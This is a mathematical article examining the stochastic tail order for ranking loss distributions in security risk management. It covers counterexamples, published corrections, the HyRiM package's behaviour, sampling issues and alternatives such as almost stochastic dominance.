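Rass and colleagues originally claimed that the tail order ranks every pair of losses in the class for which they defined it, which would make an ultrafilter unnecessary. Their second lemma, from 2016, states that for any two such losses, the moments of one are no higher than those of the other from some point on. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory*, by the same three authors, repeated the claim in 2017 and added that the order does not depend on how the hyperreal numbers are constructed.

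The proof of the lemma compares the two densities just below the upper limit. It assumes that one density stays above the other from some point on, but Bürgin pointed out in 2020 that this need not be so. Two continuous curves can cross infinitely often on the way to the limit, for example if their difference is (3 − x) sin(1/(3 − x)), which tends to 0 as x approaches 3 but changes sign infinitely often. This left a gap in the proof, although the lemma might still have been true. For most of the time spent on the thesis, Bürgin believed that it was true and looked for another proof, until Jeremias Epperlein found a counterexample.

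### Two losses that overtake each other forever

Epperlein's counterexample uses two discrete losses with infinitely many possible values. Here is a version with convenient numbers:

- S is 2.9 with probability 1/2 and 2.99 with probability 3/8. It is 2.9999 with probability 3/32, 2.999999 with probability 3/128, and so on, with two more nines and a quarter of the probability each time.
- T is 2.9 with probability 3/4. It is 2.999 with probability 3/16, 2.99999 with probability 3/64, and so on in the same way.

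Both losses come arbitrarily close to 3 but never reach it. At each of the levels below, one loss is twice as likely as the other to exceed the level, and they take turns:

| Level | Chance that S exceeds it | Chance that T exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2.99 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2.999 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 2.9999 | 1/32 | 1/16 |

If we divide the k-th moment by 3ᵏ, a loss of x counts as (x/3)ᵏ. For large k, this is close to 1 if x is close enough to 3 and close to 0 otherwise. At k = 1,000, a loss of 2.99 counts as 0.035, a loss of 2.999 as 0.72 and a loss of 2.9999 as 0.97. The divided moment is therefore roughly the chance that the loss exceeds a certain level, which rises towards 3 as k grows.

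| k | k-th moment of S, divided by 3ᵏ | k-th moment of T, divided by 3ᵏ | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.410 | 0.269 | T |
| 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.197 | S |
| 10,000 | 0.098 | 0.068 | T |
| 100,000 | 0.034 | 0.049 | S |

From k = 1,000 on, multiplying k by 100 divides both figures by about four and keeps their order, so the reversals never stop. The tail order therefore ranks neither loss above the other. Someone with disutility xᵏ prefers T at k = 100, S at k = 1,000 and T again at k = 10,000, and greater aversion to large losses never produces a lasting preference.

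### Smooth densities

The thesis left open whether requiring continuous densities would rule out such pairs. Bürgin and colleagues proved that it does not, even if the densities must be smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order.

Their construction divides the interval from a to b at points that come closer and closer to b, and puts a smooth bump of height at most 1 into each gap. Let h₀ be the lowest bump, h₁ the next, and so on. The densities f and g use the same bumps with different weights:

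f = d h₀ + c₁h₁ + ⅔c₂h₂ + c₃h₃ + ⅔c₄h₄ + …

g = d′h₀ + ⅔c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + ⅔c₃h₃ + c₄h₄ + …

Apart from the lowest bump, f is higher on the odd-numbered bumps and g on the even-numbered ones. The weights d and d′ only serve to bring each total probability to 1. The other weights follow one at a time:

1. Fix c₁ and ignore all later bumps for now. The last bump decides the high moments, and f is higher there. So there is an exponent ℓ₁ at which f has the larger moment, however much probability g has on the lowest bump.
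2. The two moments at ℓ₁ differ by some positive amount. If no later weight is greater than c₂, all the later bumps together add at most c₂ times the area under the curve x^ℓ₁ between a and b. Choose c₂ so small that this is less than the difference. Nothing added later can then reverse the comparison at ℓ₁.
3. Now the last bump is h₂, where g is higher. So there is a larger exponent ℓ₂ at which g has the larger moment. Choose c₃ small enough to protect this comparison too.
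4. Continue in the same way with h₃, h₄ and so on.

As a result, f has the larger moment at ℓ₁, ℓ₃, ℓ₅ and so on, while g has the larger moment at ℓ₂, ℓ₄, ℓ₆ and so on. If the weights shrink fast enough, both densities are smooth even at b, where they and all their derivatives are zero, so the derivative test cannot distinguish them either.

These densities have infinitely many peaks, which no realistic model would have. But the same problem occurs with densities that have only one. Take a smooth density h with a single peak, and an interval on its falling side where its slope is always below −K for some positive K. Construct f and g on that interval, and let L be a number that their slopes never exceed. Now mix f and h, giving f the weight K/(K + L), and mix g and h in the same proportion. On the interval, the slope of each mixture is less than

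L × K/(K + L) − K × L/(K + L) = 0,

so both mixtures still fall there and have only one peak. Their moments differ by K/(K + L) times the difference between the moments of f and g, so they keep overtaking each other. A smaller weight on f and g works as well, so both mixtures can look exactly like h on any graph. Above the interval, they are in fact identical.

Mixing can also turn comparable losses into incomparable ones. Bürgin and colleagues add two more densities with the same bumps. The table shows what multiple of c₁, c₂ and so on each density has on the bumps above the lowest:

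| Density | Odd-numbered bumps | Even-numbered bumps |
|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 2/3 |
| g | 2/3 | 1 |
| Low | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| High | 5/3 | 1 |

The tail order ranks "low" as better than g and g as better than "high", because on each of these bumps the density of "low" is no higher than that of g, and the density of g is no higher than that of "high". But an even mixture of "low" and "high" has the multiples 1 and 2/3, so it is f, and the tail order does not rank f against g. The tail order can therefore rank three actions but fail to rank one of them against a coin toss between the other two.

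### Infinitely many equal moments

Two different smooth densities can also have the same k-th moment for infinitely many k. Bürgin and colleagues show this by constructing the difference between the densities, again from bumps that approach b. A group of n + 2 separate bumps has n + 2 adjustable weights. Requiring the group's moments 0 through n to be zero gives only n + 1 linear equations, so they have a solution in which the weights are not all zero.

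Each new group therefore leaves the moments that are already zero unchanged if n is large enough. We then scale the group to cancel the remaining difference at one higher exponent. Repeating this gives a function with infinitely many zero moments. If we add a small multiple of this function to a density, and separately subtract the same multiple from the original density, we get two densities that agree in all these moments.

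This method does not let us choose the exponents. By the Müntz–Szász theorem, their reciprocals must have a finite sum. Bürgin and colleagues conjecture that this is the only restriction, meaning that for every increasing sequence of positive whole numbers that satisfies it, some continuous function on the interval, not identically zero, has all the corresponding moments equal to zero.

The conjecture has a short proof. By the same theorem, there are two losses X and Y with different distributions that agree in all these moments. X and Y may not have continuous densities, so we multiply each by an independent random factor M that has a smooth density and is always very close to 1. The k-th moment of XM is E[Xᵏ] E[Mᵏ], and that of YM is E[Yᵏ] E[Mᵏ], so XM and YM agree in every moment in which X and Y do. M also gives XM and YM smooth densities, and the difference between these densities is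 the function we need.

### How the ultrafilter decides the ranking

The hyperreal numbers do rank S against T, but which one is better depends on the ultrafilter, because each loss has the lower moment at infinitely many positions. *Euler's Series for Sine and Cosine. An Interpretation in Nonstandard Analysis* (2023) proves that free ultrafilters exist using Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. The same method gives one ultrafilter under which S is better and another under which T is better.

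The special ultrafilters that never tie two different losses do not avoid this. They contain no set of positions whose reciprocals have a finite sum. But S and T are each ahead on infinitely many stretches in which k grows by a factor of about ten. The reciprocals of the whole numbers in each stretch add up to about 2.3, so the sum is infinite both for the positions where S is ahead and for those where T is ahead. One special ultrafilter therefore contains the first set, and another contains the second.

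For smooth densities, Bürgin and colleagues adjust the construction with bumps so that each reversal lasts from an exponent ℓ to at least 2ℓ. The reciprocals of the exponents in each stretch then sum to at least 1/2, and the same argument applies. This refutes the claim that the ranking does not depend on how one constructs the hyperreal numbers.

### Lower moments without a thinner tail

The claim that extreme events are less likely under the preferred loss means that, above some level, this loss is never more likely than the other to exceed a given threshold. Bürgin and colleagues showed that this can fail even for pairs that the tail order ranks.

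In one example, the loss V is 1.5 with probability 1/2, about 1.67 with probability 1/4, and in general 2 − 1/(n + 1) with probability 1/2ⁿ. We obtain W by moving each value halfway towards the next, making it slightly less probable, and giving the remaining probability, about 0.035 in total, to a loss of 1.25. The reductions in probability are small enough that no value multiplied by its probability becomes smaller. Since the moved values are larger, the same is true when they are raised to higher powers. Every moment of W is therefore higher than the corresponding moment of V, and the tail order ranks V as better.

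The reductions also shrink quickly as the values approach 2, which has this effect on the exceedance probabilities:

| Level | Chance that V exceeds it | Chance that W exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.500 | 0.965 |
| 1.60 | 0.500 | 0.491 |
| 1.69 | 0.250 | 0.491 |
| 1.72 | 0.250 | 0.247 |

The pattern continues up to 2. For levels between each value of V and the next value of W, V is much less likely than W to exceed the level, and for levels between that value of W and the next value of V, V is slightly more likely to exceed it. So there is no level above which V is always the safer choice. If we spread each probability over a short interval, we get a pair with continuous densities and the same property.

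Two losses can cross infinitely many times and still be comparable, as V and W are. W's advantages are too small, even combined, to make any of its moments lower than V's. S and T are incomparable because their advantages alternate, and each is large enough to determine which loss has the lower moments over some range of orders.

### Why the mean-first order does not have this problem

The mean-first order, which ranks every pair of bounded losses, corresponds to the disutility exp(sx) for very small s. For a bounded loss X, the expected disutility E[exp(sX)] is an analytic function of s, including at s = 0, so the difference between two such functions cannot keep changing sign as s approaches 0.

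The tail order depends on how E[Xᵏ] compares between two actions as k grows without limit. For positive losses, E[Xᵏ] is also an analytic function of k when k can be any real number. But an analytic function can keep changing sign as its argument grows. For example, sin(s) does so even though it is positive for every small positive s. Losses from a finite list are an exception, because the worst loss that has different probabilities under the two actions eventually determines the sign of the difference between their moments.

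### Classes that the tail order ranks completely

Preventing infinitely many crossings is enough to make the order total. Bürgin and colleagues consider classes of piecewise continuous densities on bounded intervals. The tail order ranks every pair in such a class if, for any two densities, we can divide the range of losses into finitely many intervals, with one density at least as high as the other throughout each interval. The highest interval on which the two densities differ decides the comparison.

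This gives the following totally ordered classes of bounded positive losses:

- losses with finitely many possible values
- losses whose density is constant on each of finitely many intervals, as in a histogram
- losses whose density is a polynomial on each of finitely many intervals
- losses whose density is analytic on each of finitely many intervals, including the endpoints

The last class contains the two before it. We can also combine it with the first, because the exceedance curves of any two losses in the combined class cross only finitely often.

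For analytic densities, the proof uses the *identity theorem*. Suppose two densities are analytic on a closed, bounded interval and equal at infinitely many points in it. These points must accumulate somewhere in the interval. At the accumulation point, the difference between the densities is zero, and so are all its derivatives. Its power series there is therefore zero, so the difference is zero on the whole interval. Two densities that are not identical on the interval can therefore cross only finitely often in it.

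The endpoints matter because the crossings may accumulate there. The function

exp(−1/(b − x)) sin(1/(b − x))

is analytic at every x below b, and it and all its derivatives tend to zero as x approaches b. But it changes sign at b − 1/π, b − 1/(2π), b − 1/(3π) and so on. If we add a small multiple of it to a constant density on an interval ending at b, and adjust the density far below b to keep the total probability at 1, we get a smooth density that crosses the original one infinitely often.

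The order of these two densities' moments also keeps reversing without end. For b = 3 and large k, the saddle-point method, a standard way of estimating such integrals, shows that the order reverses each time the square root of k grows by about 6. Requiring densities to be analytic below the upper limit but not at it would therefore not be enough to make the tail order total.

Many familiar models meet the full condition. Normal, exponential and gamma densities are analytic at every positive loss, so the tail order ranks every pair of them if we cut them off at a positive lower limit and an upper limit. The same is true of density estimates built from normal curves and cut off in the same way. *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2022) recommends such estimates but warns of numerical difficulties when the deciding point is far from most of the data.

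Analyticity is sufficient but not necessary for the tail order to be total. Beta densities rescaled to the same interval may not be analytic at its ends, but any two different ones cross at most twice, so the tail order ranks them all. We can also measure losses on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one, and require the densities on that scale to be piecewise analytic. This works because a continuous, increasing change of scale moves the crossings without creating new ones.

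All the classes in the list are closed under mixing if we allow any finite number of pieces. For example, a mixture of two piecewise polynomial densities is again piecewise polynomial. Mixing losses from these classes therefore never produces an incomparable pair, although it did with "low" and "high".

### Can we approximate the other losses?

Rass, König and colleagues prove that piecewise polynomial densities can approximate every continuous density on a bounded interval as closely as we like. Karl Weierstrass proved that, for any distance we choose, some polynomial stays within that distance of the density throughout the interval. The polynomial may fall slightly below zero, so we replace its negative values with zero and rescale the result to make the total probability 1. Both changes become negligible as the polynomial gets closer to the density.

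They tested the method by approximating a density estimated from artificial data with *Bernstein polynomials*, a standard family for this purpose. They doubled the degree until the largest error was below 0.1, then searched for the lowest degree that met this target. It was 2,456, even though they describe the target as crude. The lemma needs only one polynomial, but joining many short pieces of low degree can be much easier, and the paper mentions straight lines and splines as simpler options.

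A more serious problem is that the ranking depends on the approximation. The repair costs G and H from the previous section both have density 0 at their upper limit of 3, and the tail order ranks H as better because its density falls to zero faster. If we approximate H with a density that is 0.001 at the limit and leave G as it is, G becomes better. Reducing the permitted error does not help, because any positive density at the limit has the same effect.

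The approximation doesn't change the ranking when the two densities differ enough at the limit. If neither approximation is off by more than ε anywhere, and the original densities differ by more than 2ε at the limit, then the approximations have the same order there and the tail order ranks them as it ranks the originals. D has a density of 0.5 at the limit and G a density of 0, so even an error of 0.1 could not reverse their ranking. If the two densities are equal at the limit, approximations with arbitrarily small errors can give either ranking.

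Rass and colleagues defend approximating loss distributions by arguing that, in security risk management, these are usually subjective estimates anyway, so a small additional error hardly matters. This is reasonable for a ranking that small errors seldom change, such as the ranking by the mean. But the tail order can depend entirely on the density at a single point, so an error that barely affects how well the distribution describes the loss may still decide the ranking.

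The same paper suggests dividing the range of losses into finitely many categories, which makes every pair comparable. But the result can depend on where the categories begin. If the worst category contains all losses above 2.99, S is better, because its chance of falling into that category is 1/8 and T's is 1/4. If the worst category starts above 2.9 or above 2.999, T is better. The paper presents this freedom as an advantage, because decision makers can choose categories that reflect their attitude to risk. But part of the ranking then comes from the choice of categories and not from the tail order.

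### The two corrections

Rass and colleagues corrected their 2016 paper in two ways. Their draft submitted in February 2022 changes the class of losses by requiring continuous densities to be piecewise polynomial.

This repair works for losses with densities. The difference between two piecewise polynomial densities is also piecewise polynomial, so it changes sign only finitely often. One density is therefore lower on the highest interval where they differ. The loss with that density ranks as better, and above some level, extreme losses are no more likely under it than under the other. The joint paper also shows how to find the ranking in finitely many steps. We divide the range into pieces on which both densities are polynomials and apply the derivative test at the upper end of the highest piece. If all derivatives agree, the densities are identical on that piece and we move down to the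 next. A polynomial has only finitely many nonzero derivatives, so the procedure always ends.

The draft does not repair the discrete case. It still defines a discrete loss as one with values in a countably infinite set, so S and T remain in the class although the tail order does not rank them. The proof in its appendix uses a finite set of values for discrete losses, which suggests that the authors intended the set to be finite. Requiring finitely many possible values would fix this.

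In the correction that the journal published in September 2025, Rass and colleagues instead leave the class as it was in 2016 and add the condition that the densities f₁ and f₂ of the two losses being compared must satisfy f₁(a) ≠ f₂(a), where a is the upper limit of their joint range. They add it to the lemma about moments, the theorem about hyperreal numbers and the theorem about extreme events.

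For continuous densities, all three statements are then true. If f₁ is lower than f₂ at a, it is also lower on some interval that ends at a. The first loss therefore has lower moments from some order on, and it is less likely to exceed any level in that interval below a. Every free ultrafilter gives the same ranking. These are also the pairs that every sufficiently close approximation ranks correctly.

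But the condition excludes many pairs that the tail order can rank. It excludes any two losses whose densities fall to zero at a common upper limit, such as G and H, whose densities are both 0 at 3. It also excludes pairs with different upper limits if the density of the loss with the higher limit falls to zero there. Both densities are then zero at that point, although the loss with the lower limit is clearly better in the tail order. The 2022 draft covers such pairs if the densities are piecewise polynomial. The published condition, however, covers densities that are not piecewise polynomial, such as exponential densities cut off at a common limit, if their values differ at that limit.

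The published correction also does not restore the total order claimed in the paper's title, because it makes individual pairs comparable without defining a class in which every pair is comparable. We could form such a class by selecting continuous densities on the same interval so that no two have the same value at the upper limit, the worst possible loss. The tail order would then rank the whole class by that value. But if the class were also closed under mixing, it could contain no more than the mixtures of two distributions, by the connectedness argument for the triangle.

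## Does a worst-case-first ranking give usable advice?

A company can always rank its actions if their loss distributions belong to a class that the tail order ranks completely. The ranking is useful only if the worst losses deserve the priority the order gives them and the data can show which action makes those losses rarer. Rass and colleagues call their ranking "practically meaningful" and illustrate it with three data sets.

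### Three rankings from data

The first data set uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates security risks from 0 to 10. Six experts scored one security installation (scenario 1), and nine others scored a second (scenario 2). Rass and colleagues sort the scores into low, medium and high, with "high" starting at 8. Three of the six scores for scenario 1 are high, compared with seven of the nine for scenario 2, so the tail order prefers scenario 1.

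The second is the simulated malware outbreak on 20 nodes. In 1,000 runs of each configuration, the malware reached every node 37 times under configuration 1 and 10 times under configuration 2, so configuration 2 is better.

The third data set contains the annual flow of the Nile from 1871 to 1970, split into two 50-year periods, and treats high flow as the loss. The highest flow was 1,370 in the earlier period and 1,170 in the later one, in units of 100 million cubic metres. The estimated density for the later period also ends at a lower flow, so the later period ranks as better.

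| Data | Observations | Preferred | Threshold x₀ | Mean of preferred option | Mean of other option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert scores | 6 and 9 | Scenario 1 | Medium | 8.23 | 8.74 |
| Malware | 1,000 and 1,000 | Configuration 2 | 9 nodes | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Nile | 50 and 50 | 1921–1970 | About 220 | 854 | 984 |

According to the paper, the preferred option is less likely to exceed any loss level above the threshold x₀. This threshold does not always separate extreme events from ordinary ones. In the outbreak simulations it is 9 infected nodes, and about 97% of outbreaks exceed that. For the Nile, the threshold of 220 is too low. The only flow below 500 was in 1913, in the earlier period, so that period was slightly less likely than the later one to exceed 500, contrary to what the threshold implies. In the recorded flows, the ranking holds only from about 740 up.

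In all three cases, comparing the means gives the same answer as the tail order. Second-order dominance does too, if we apply it to the recorded values, so every risk-averse person would agree, even without putting the worst losses first. The examples show how to apply the tail order, but it doesn't disagree with a simpler rule in any of them.

### How HyRiM decides

HyRiM, a package for the statistical language R, automates these comparisons with its "preference" function. When losses fall into categories, the function compares the probabilities of the highest category first, then moves down through the lower ones.

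For continuous losses, the package first estimates a density from bell-shaped curves around the observations, as for the derivative test. The curves' width, or *bandwidth*, is by default larger when the observations are more spread out and slightly smaller when there are more of them. According to HyRiM's *construction and handling of loss distributions*, the package cuts the estimate off five bandwidths above the largest observation.

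The code by König and Rass then calculates both densities at 512 evenly spaced points and finds the highest point at which they differ, with no minimum size for the difference. It ranks the loss with the lower density there as better. In *HyRiM*, the package's manual, Rass and König write that any region where one density exceeds the other decides the order, "no matter how small". In *Decision on preferences between loss distributions*, Rass describes the result as exact for discrete losses but only approximate for continuous ones. One reason is that the code can miss a difference that lies between two of its points.

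Games in the HyRiM package can't have empty loss categories, so the package has an option to smooth the data, which moves some probability from each category to its neighbours. This can reverse a ranking. Rass and König give an example on a scale from 1 to 5, with observations of 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 for one loss and 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 for another. The second loss ranks better before smoothing because it has never reached 5. Smoothing both with a bandwidth of one category gives the first loss about a 9% chance of category 5 and the second about 12%, so the first then ranks better.

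### The same scores ranked both ways

Rass and colleagues also compare the experts' scores without sorting them into categories, using estimated densities. This time scenario 2 is better. Both sets of scores have a maximum of 10, but the bandwidth is about 0.80 for scenario 1 and 0.35 for scenario 2, so the estimate for scenario 1 has a thicker upper tail. With HyRiM's cut-off, the estimate extends to 14.0 for scenario 1 and only to 11.7 for scenario 2.

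They give two reasons why the reversal makes sense. The first is that scenario 2 has more data and therefore a smaller bandwidth, so the ranking accounts for the greater uncertainty about scenario 1. But the number of experts explains little of the difference. With nine experts and the same spread of scores, scenario 1 would still have a bandwidth of about 0.74. Its bandwidth is larger mainly because its experts disagreed more, partly due to two low scores, 6.4 and 7.1. If those two scores had both been 8.5, the bandwidth would fall to about 0.23 and scenario 1 would rank as the better one, even though its risk scores would be higher.

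The second reason is that the probability above the largest observation represents events that nobody has recorded yet, such as *zero-day exploits* (attacks through a flaw that the defenders don't know about). This makes sense for a loss of money, which may well exceed everything on record, but a CVSS score cannot exceed 10. If we cut both estimates off at 10, the densities there are about 0.18 for scenario 1 and 0.29 for scenario 2, and scenario 1 is better again. Scenario 2 is better only if the cut-off is above about 10.5, so the comparison depends on scores that cannot occur.

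### The price of a slightly rarer worst loss

Even with exact probabilities, the advice can be hard to accept. Suppose that a company can either repair a machine or replace it:

| Action | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.8999 | 0 | 0.1001 | 1.2002 |
| Replace | 0 | 0.9000 | 0.1000 | 2.1000 |

The tail order ranks replacement as better because it makes a loss of 3 less likely by 0.0001. Over 10,000 such decisions, replacement on average prevents one loss of 3 but raises the total loss by about 9,000 units.

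The difference between the k-th moments, repair minus replacement, is

0.8999 − 0.9 × 2ᵏ + 0.0001 × 3ᵏ.

With the disutility xᵏ, replacement has the higher expected disutility for every whole number k from 1 to 22 and the lower one from 23 on. At k = 23, a loss of 3 is about 94 billion times as bad as a loss of 1. More generally, replacement has the lower expected disutility only for someone who considers the step from a loss of 2 to a loss of 3 more than 8,999 times as bad as the step from 1 to 2.

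A company that would go bankrupt at a loss of 3 has reason to give that loss a very large weight. But under the tail order, it should pay 0.9 units on average to lower its chance of bankruptcy from 10.01% to 10%.

### Ranking by rare events in a sample

In practice, the company has to estimate these probabilities. Suppose the worst category has a true probability of 0.010 under one action and 0.012 under another, and the company has 500 observations of each. It should expect to see the worst category five times under the first action and six times under the second.

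In about 32% of such samples, the better action has more observations in the worst category. In another 12%, the counts are equal, and the ranking depends on the next category. If that category is equally likely to rank either action first, about 38% of the samples give the wrong ranking. The company would need about 15,000 observations of each action to reduce this error rate to 5%.

Ranking repair and replacement by worst case first would take about 49 million observations. Ten observations of each are enough to identify the action with the lower mean more than 99.9% of the time.

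The worst loss may also be missing from the data. If its probability is 0.001, it has about a 61% chance of never occurring in 500 observations. The action then ranks ahead of any action for which the company has recorded that loss even once.

Rass and colleagues leave statistical inference to later work, so they do not check whether chance could explain their rankings. Chance is a poor explanation for the malware data, because a gap as large as 37 to 10 would be very unlikely if the two configurations were equally risky. The expert scores are much weaker evidence. If we assigned the 15 ratings to the two scenarios at random, scenario 1 would get three or fewer high ratings about 29% of the time. The two scenarios also had different raters, so the difference in scores may come from the raters.

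Rass and colleagues report that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security discourages the formula "risk = damage × likelihood", partly because an exact formula can create an illusion of accuracy. The same criticism applies to a ranking that depends on whether a rare event happened five times or six.

### Moving a category boundary

Broad categories contain more observations, so sampling error has less influence on the ranking. But someone has to decide where the categories begin. For the experts' scores, the start of the "high" category determines which scenario is better:

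| "High" starts at | Share of high scores, scenario 1 | Share of high scores, scenario 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 78% | Scenario 1 |
| 9 | 50% | 44% | Scenario 2 |
| 10 | 17% | 22% | Scenario 1 |

A boundary at 9 is not far-fetched, because version 3 of CVSS itself starts its highest category, "critical", there.

### Do the authors' replies help?

The main argument for the tail order is that an organisation can absorb small losses, so extreme ones should determine the ranking. Rass and colleagues add that IT risk managers worry about events that could do great damage but have left little evidence so far.

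Resilience is a reason to choose replacement over repair only if the company can absorb a loss of 2 as easily as a loss of 1. If its reserves cover only a loss of 1, the expected loss beyond them is 0.20 for repair and 1.10 for replacement, so it should repair. Evidence about extreme events is also scarce, which is another reason to be careful with a ranking that depends on that evidence alone.

The second reply, that decision makers can express their attitude to risk by choosing the categories, works well for a company with a known breaking point. If it can absorb losses of 1 and 2 but not 3, it can put 1 and 2 in one category, and the tail order then compares only the chances of a loss of 3. The top category decides nearly every comparison, because two actions seldom have exactly the same probability of a loss in that category. The ranking therefore amounts to comparing exceedance probabilities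 at a single level, which is easy to explain and needs no moments or hyperreal numbers. The company should choose that level from its finances before it looks at the data, so that nobody can pick a boundary to get the result they want.

Most companies have no such breaking point, so a loss just below the boundary is nearly as bad for them as one just above it. Rass and colleagues mention earlier work that derives the categories from a person's utility function. But a company that knows its utility function can compare expected disutilities directly, without letting the top category override all the others.

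### Testing for dominance instead

HyRiM's preference function ranks one action above the other unless it finds no difference at all. A statistical test can also be inconclusive until there is enough evidence. Most tests of stochastic dominance require the company to fix the number of observations in advance. If it checks after every new incident and stops at the first significant result, false alarms become more frequent than the test's stated error rate. Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Betting on Bets*, construct tests that remain valid no matter when the company stops.

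The tests work like a series of bets. Suppose someone claims that a loss X first-order dominates a loss Y, meaning X is no more likely than Y to exceed any given level. A sceptic starts with €1. Before seeing each new pair of losses, she chooses a level z and stakes a fraction λ of her money. If X exceeds z and Y does not, she wins as much as she staked. If Y exceeds z and X does not, she loses the stake. Otherwise, she gets it back.

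If the claim is true, no bet is in the sceptic's favour, so her expected wealth never rises above €1. Ville's inequality then implies that her chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1/20. The company can check after every pair and reject the claim as soon as she has €20, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true claim.

How fast her wealth grows when the claim is false depends on the stake. If she wins a bet with probability p and loses it with probability q, the expected growth of the logarithm of her wealth is

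p log(1 + λ) + q log(1 − λ),

which is largest at λ = (p − q)/(p + q). She does not know p and q, so she estimates them from earlier pairs. She also spreads her money over many levels and gradually moves it to those where the claim seems most wrong. Arnold and colleagues prove that if the claim is false and enough of her money stays on levels where it fails, her wealth grows exponentially and the test eventually rejects the claim. They assume that the pairs are independent of each other and have the same distribution, but the two losses within a pair may depend on each other.

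In one simulation, the test needed an average of 117 pairs to reject a false claim, while the best of three older tests needed 126. All three older tests exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms under continuous checking.

The tests also work for categories that have an order but no agreed numerical values, as in many IT risk assessments. Arnold and colleagues analyse 849 pairs of results for the baseball pitcher Blake Snell, comparing his first and third meetings with the same batter in a game. Each result falls into one of five categories, from an out to a home run. After about 500 pairs, the sceptic's €1 had grown to more than €100, which is strong evidence against the claim that batters do no better at the third meeting.

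By the same method, 500 observations are far too few to distinguish probabilities of 0.010 and 0.012. Even a sceptic who knew both probabilities would need about 33,000 independent pairs to refute the claim that the riskier action is no more likely to cause the worst loss. For repair and replacement, she could refute the claim that replacement dominates repair after about six pairs, by betting on losses above 1, but she would need about 100 million pairs to refute the claim that repair dominates replacement. With any realistic amount of data, the company could therefore rule out that replacement dominates but not that repair does, although the tail order recommends replacement.

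It is harder to establish that one loss dominates another than to refute it. Arnold and colleagues show that no test of this kind can gain evidence for dominance in every case where it holds. With continuous or unbounded losses, the two exceedance curves come arbitrarily close at the ends of the range, where no amount of data can show which is lower. A test can establish dominance only on a restricted range, and only if the curves are at least some fixed distance apart there. The test therefore has to leave out the losses just below the upper limit, which decide the tail order.

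## Can more pairs be ranked without ranking all of them?

Dominance does not rank repair against replacement, even though replacement's only advantage is a 0.0001 lower chance of a loss of 3. The company can rank some of the pairs that dominance leaves out without switching to a rule that ranks every pair. It can extend dominance by disregarding extreme preferences, taking its other risks into account, or comparing totals over many repetitions of the same choice.

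### Almost stochastic dominance

In 2002, Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed *almost stochastic dominance*, which measures violations of dominance by area. The *violation ratio* of X against Y is the area between the exceedance curves where X's curve is higher, divided by the total area between the curves. X almost dominates Y if this ratio is at most ε, a tolerance below 1/2 that the user chooses. Ordinary first-order dominance requires a ratio of zero, as *Almost Dominance* (2023) points out.

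A's exceedance curve is 0.30 below B's between losses of 1 and 2, and 0.05 above it between 2 and 3. Both intervals have length 1, so the area favouring A is 0.30, the area favouring B is 0.05, and the violation ratio is 0.05/(0.30 + 0.05) = 1/7.

The ratio determines who agrees with the ranking. The expected disutility of Y minus that of X is the area between the curves, counted as positive where X's is lower and negative where Y's is lower, with each part weighted by the slope of the disutility function there. If the slope is always between m and M, the difference is at least

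m × (area favouring X) − M × (area favouring Y).

With a violation ratio of r, this is nonnegative if M/m is at most (1 − r)/r. The limit is exact, because someone with slope M wherever Y's curve is lower and slope m everywhere else prefers Y once M/m exceeds it. For A and B the limit is 6, the same threshold found earlier for the step from 2 to 3 relative to the step from 1 to 2.

The table gives the limit for several pairs from earlier sections:

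| Lower mean | Higher mean | Violation ratio | Largest M/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Replacement | 0.00011 | 8,999 |
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 10 | Normal, mean 116, standard deviation 20 | 0.014 | 70 |
| A | B | 0.143 | 6 |
| Loss of 1,999 with probability 0.001, otherwise 0 | Certain loss of 2 | 0.4999 | 1.0005 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, the rule ranks the first two pairs, as most people would, but not the others. With a higher tolerance, it ranks more pairs, but the rankings match fewer people's preferences. Since the two areas differ by the difference between the means, the ratio is below 1/2 whenever X has the lower mean. Raising ε towards 1/2 therefore gradually changes the rule from dominance to a comparison of means. Two losses with equal means have a ratio of exactly 1/2, so the rule cannot rank a certain loss of 2 against an even chance of losing 1 or 3 at any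 permitted tolerance.

*Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) describes the rule as eliminating "extreme or pathological utility functions". That description fits a person who would choose replacement over repair better than it fits a company that a loss of 3 would bankrupt. Such a company may well consider the last step more than six times as bad, and a tolerance of 1/7 excludes its utility function. An adviser can avoid this by reporting the smallest tolerance at which the ranking holds and letting the client decide whether 6 is too low. The same paper calls this smallest tolerance the *minimum violation ratio*.

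### The second-order version and its correction

Leshno and Levy also proposed a version for risk-averse people that limits the *curvature* of the disutility function, the rate at which its slope rises, instead of the slope itself. With a tolerance of ε, the largest curvature may be at most 1/ε − 1 times the smallest. But they still measured violations by areas between the distribution functions, which again gives 1/7 for A and B. Their theorem would then imply that A is better for every risk averter whose curvature varies by no more than a factor of 6.

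This is false. Suppose a person's disutility function has value 0 and slope 0 at a loss of 1. Its curvature is 1 up to a loss of 11/6 and 6 above that. The expected disutility is about 0.95 for A and 0.88 for B, so this person prefers B.

Larry Tzeng, Rachel Huang and Pai-Ta Shih corrected the rule in 2013. Curvature multiplies differences in expected excess, so the rule should use the areas between the expected-excess curves. For A and B, these are 0.104 in A's favour and 0.029 in B's. The corrected ratio, which is B's share of the total area, is 0.22, so A is better for every risk averter whose curvature varies by at most a factor of about 3.6.

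Ordinary first-order dominance always implies second-order dominance, but this does not hold for the corrected rules. With a tolerance of 0.15, A almost dominates B in the first-order sense but not the second-order sense. The tolerance limits slopes in the first-order rule and curvatures in the second-order rule, so the person in the example, whose slope at a loss of 1 is zero, counts only under the second-order rule.

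### Orders between first and second

Unlike second-order dominance, first-order dominance takes into account the preferences of people who enjoy risk. In *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance*, Müller, Scarsini and colleagues (2017) wanted to cover people who are mostly risk-averse but may accept some gambles, for example to reach a target. Someone with a budget of 2 may prefer an even chance of losing 1.9 or 2.5 to a certain loss of 2.1.

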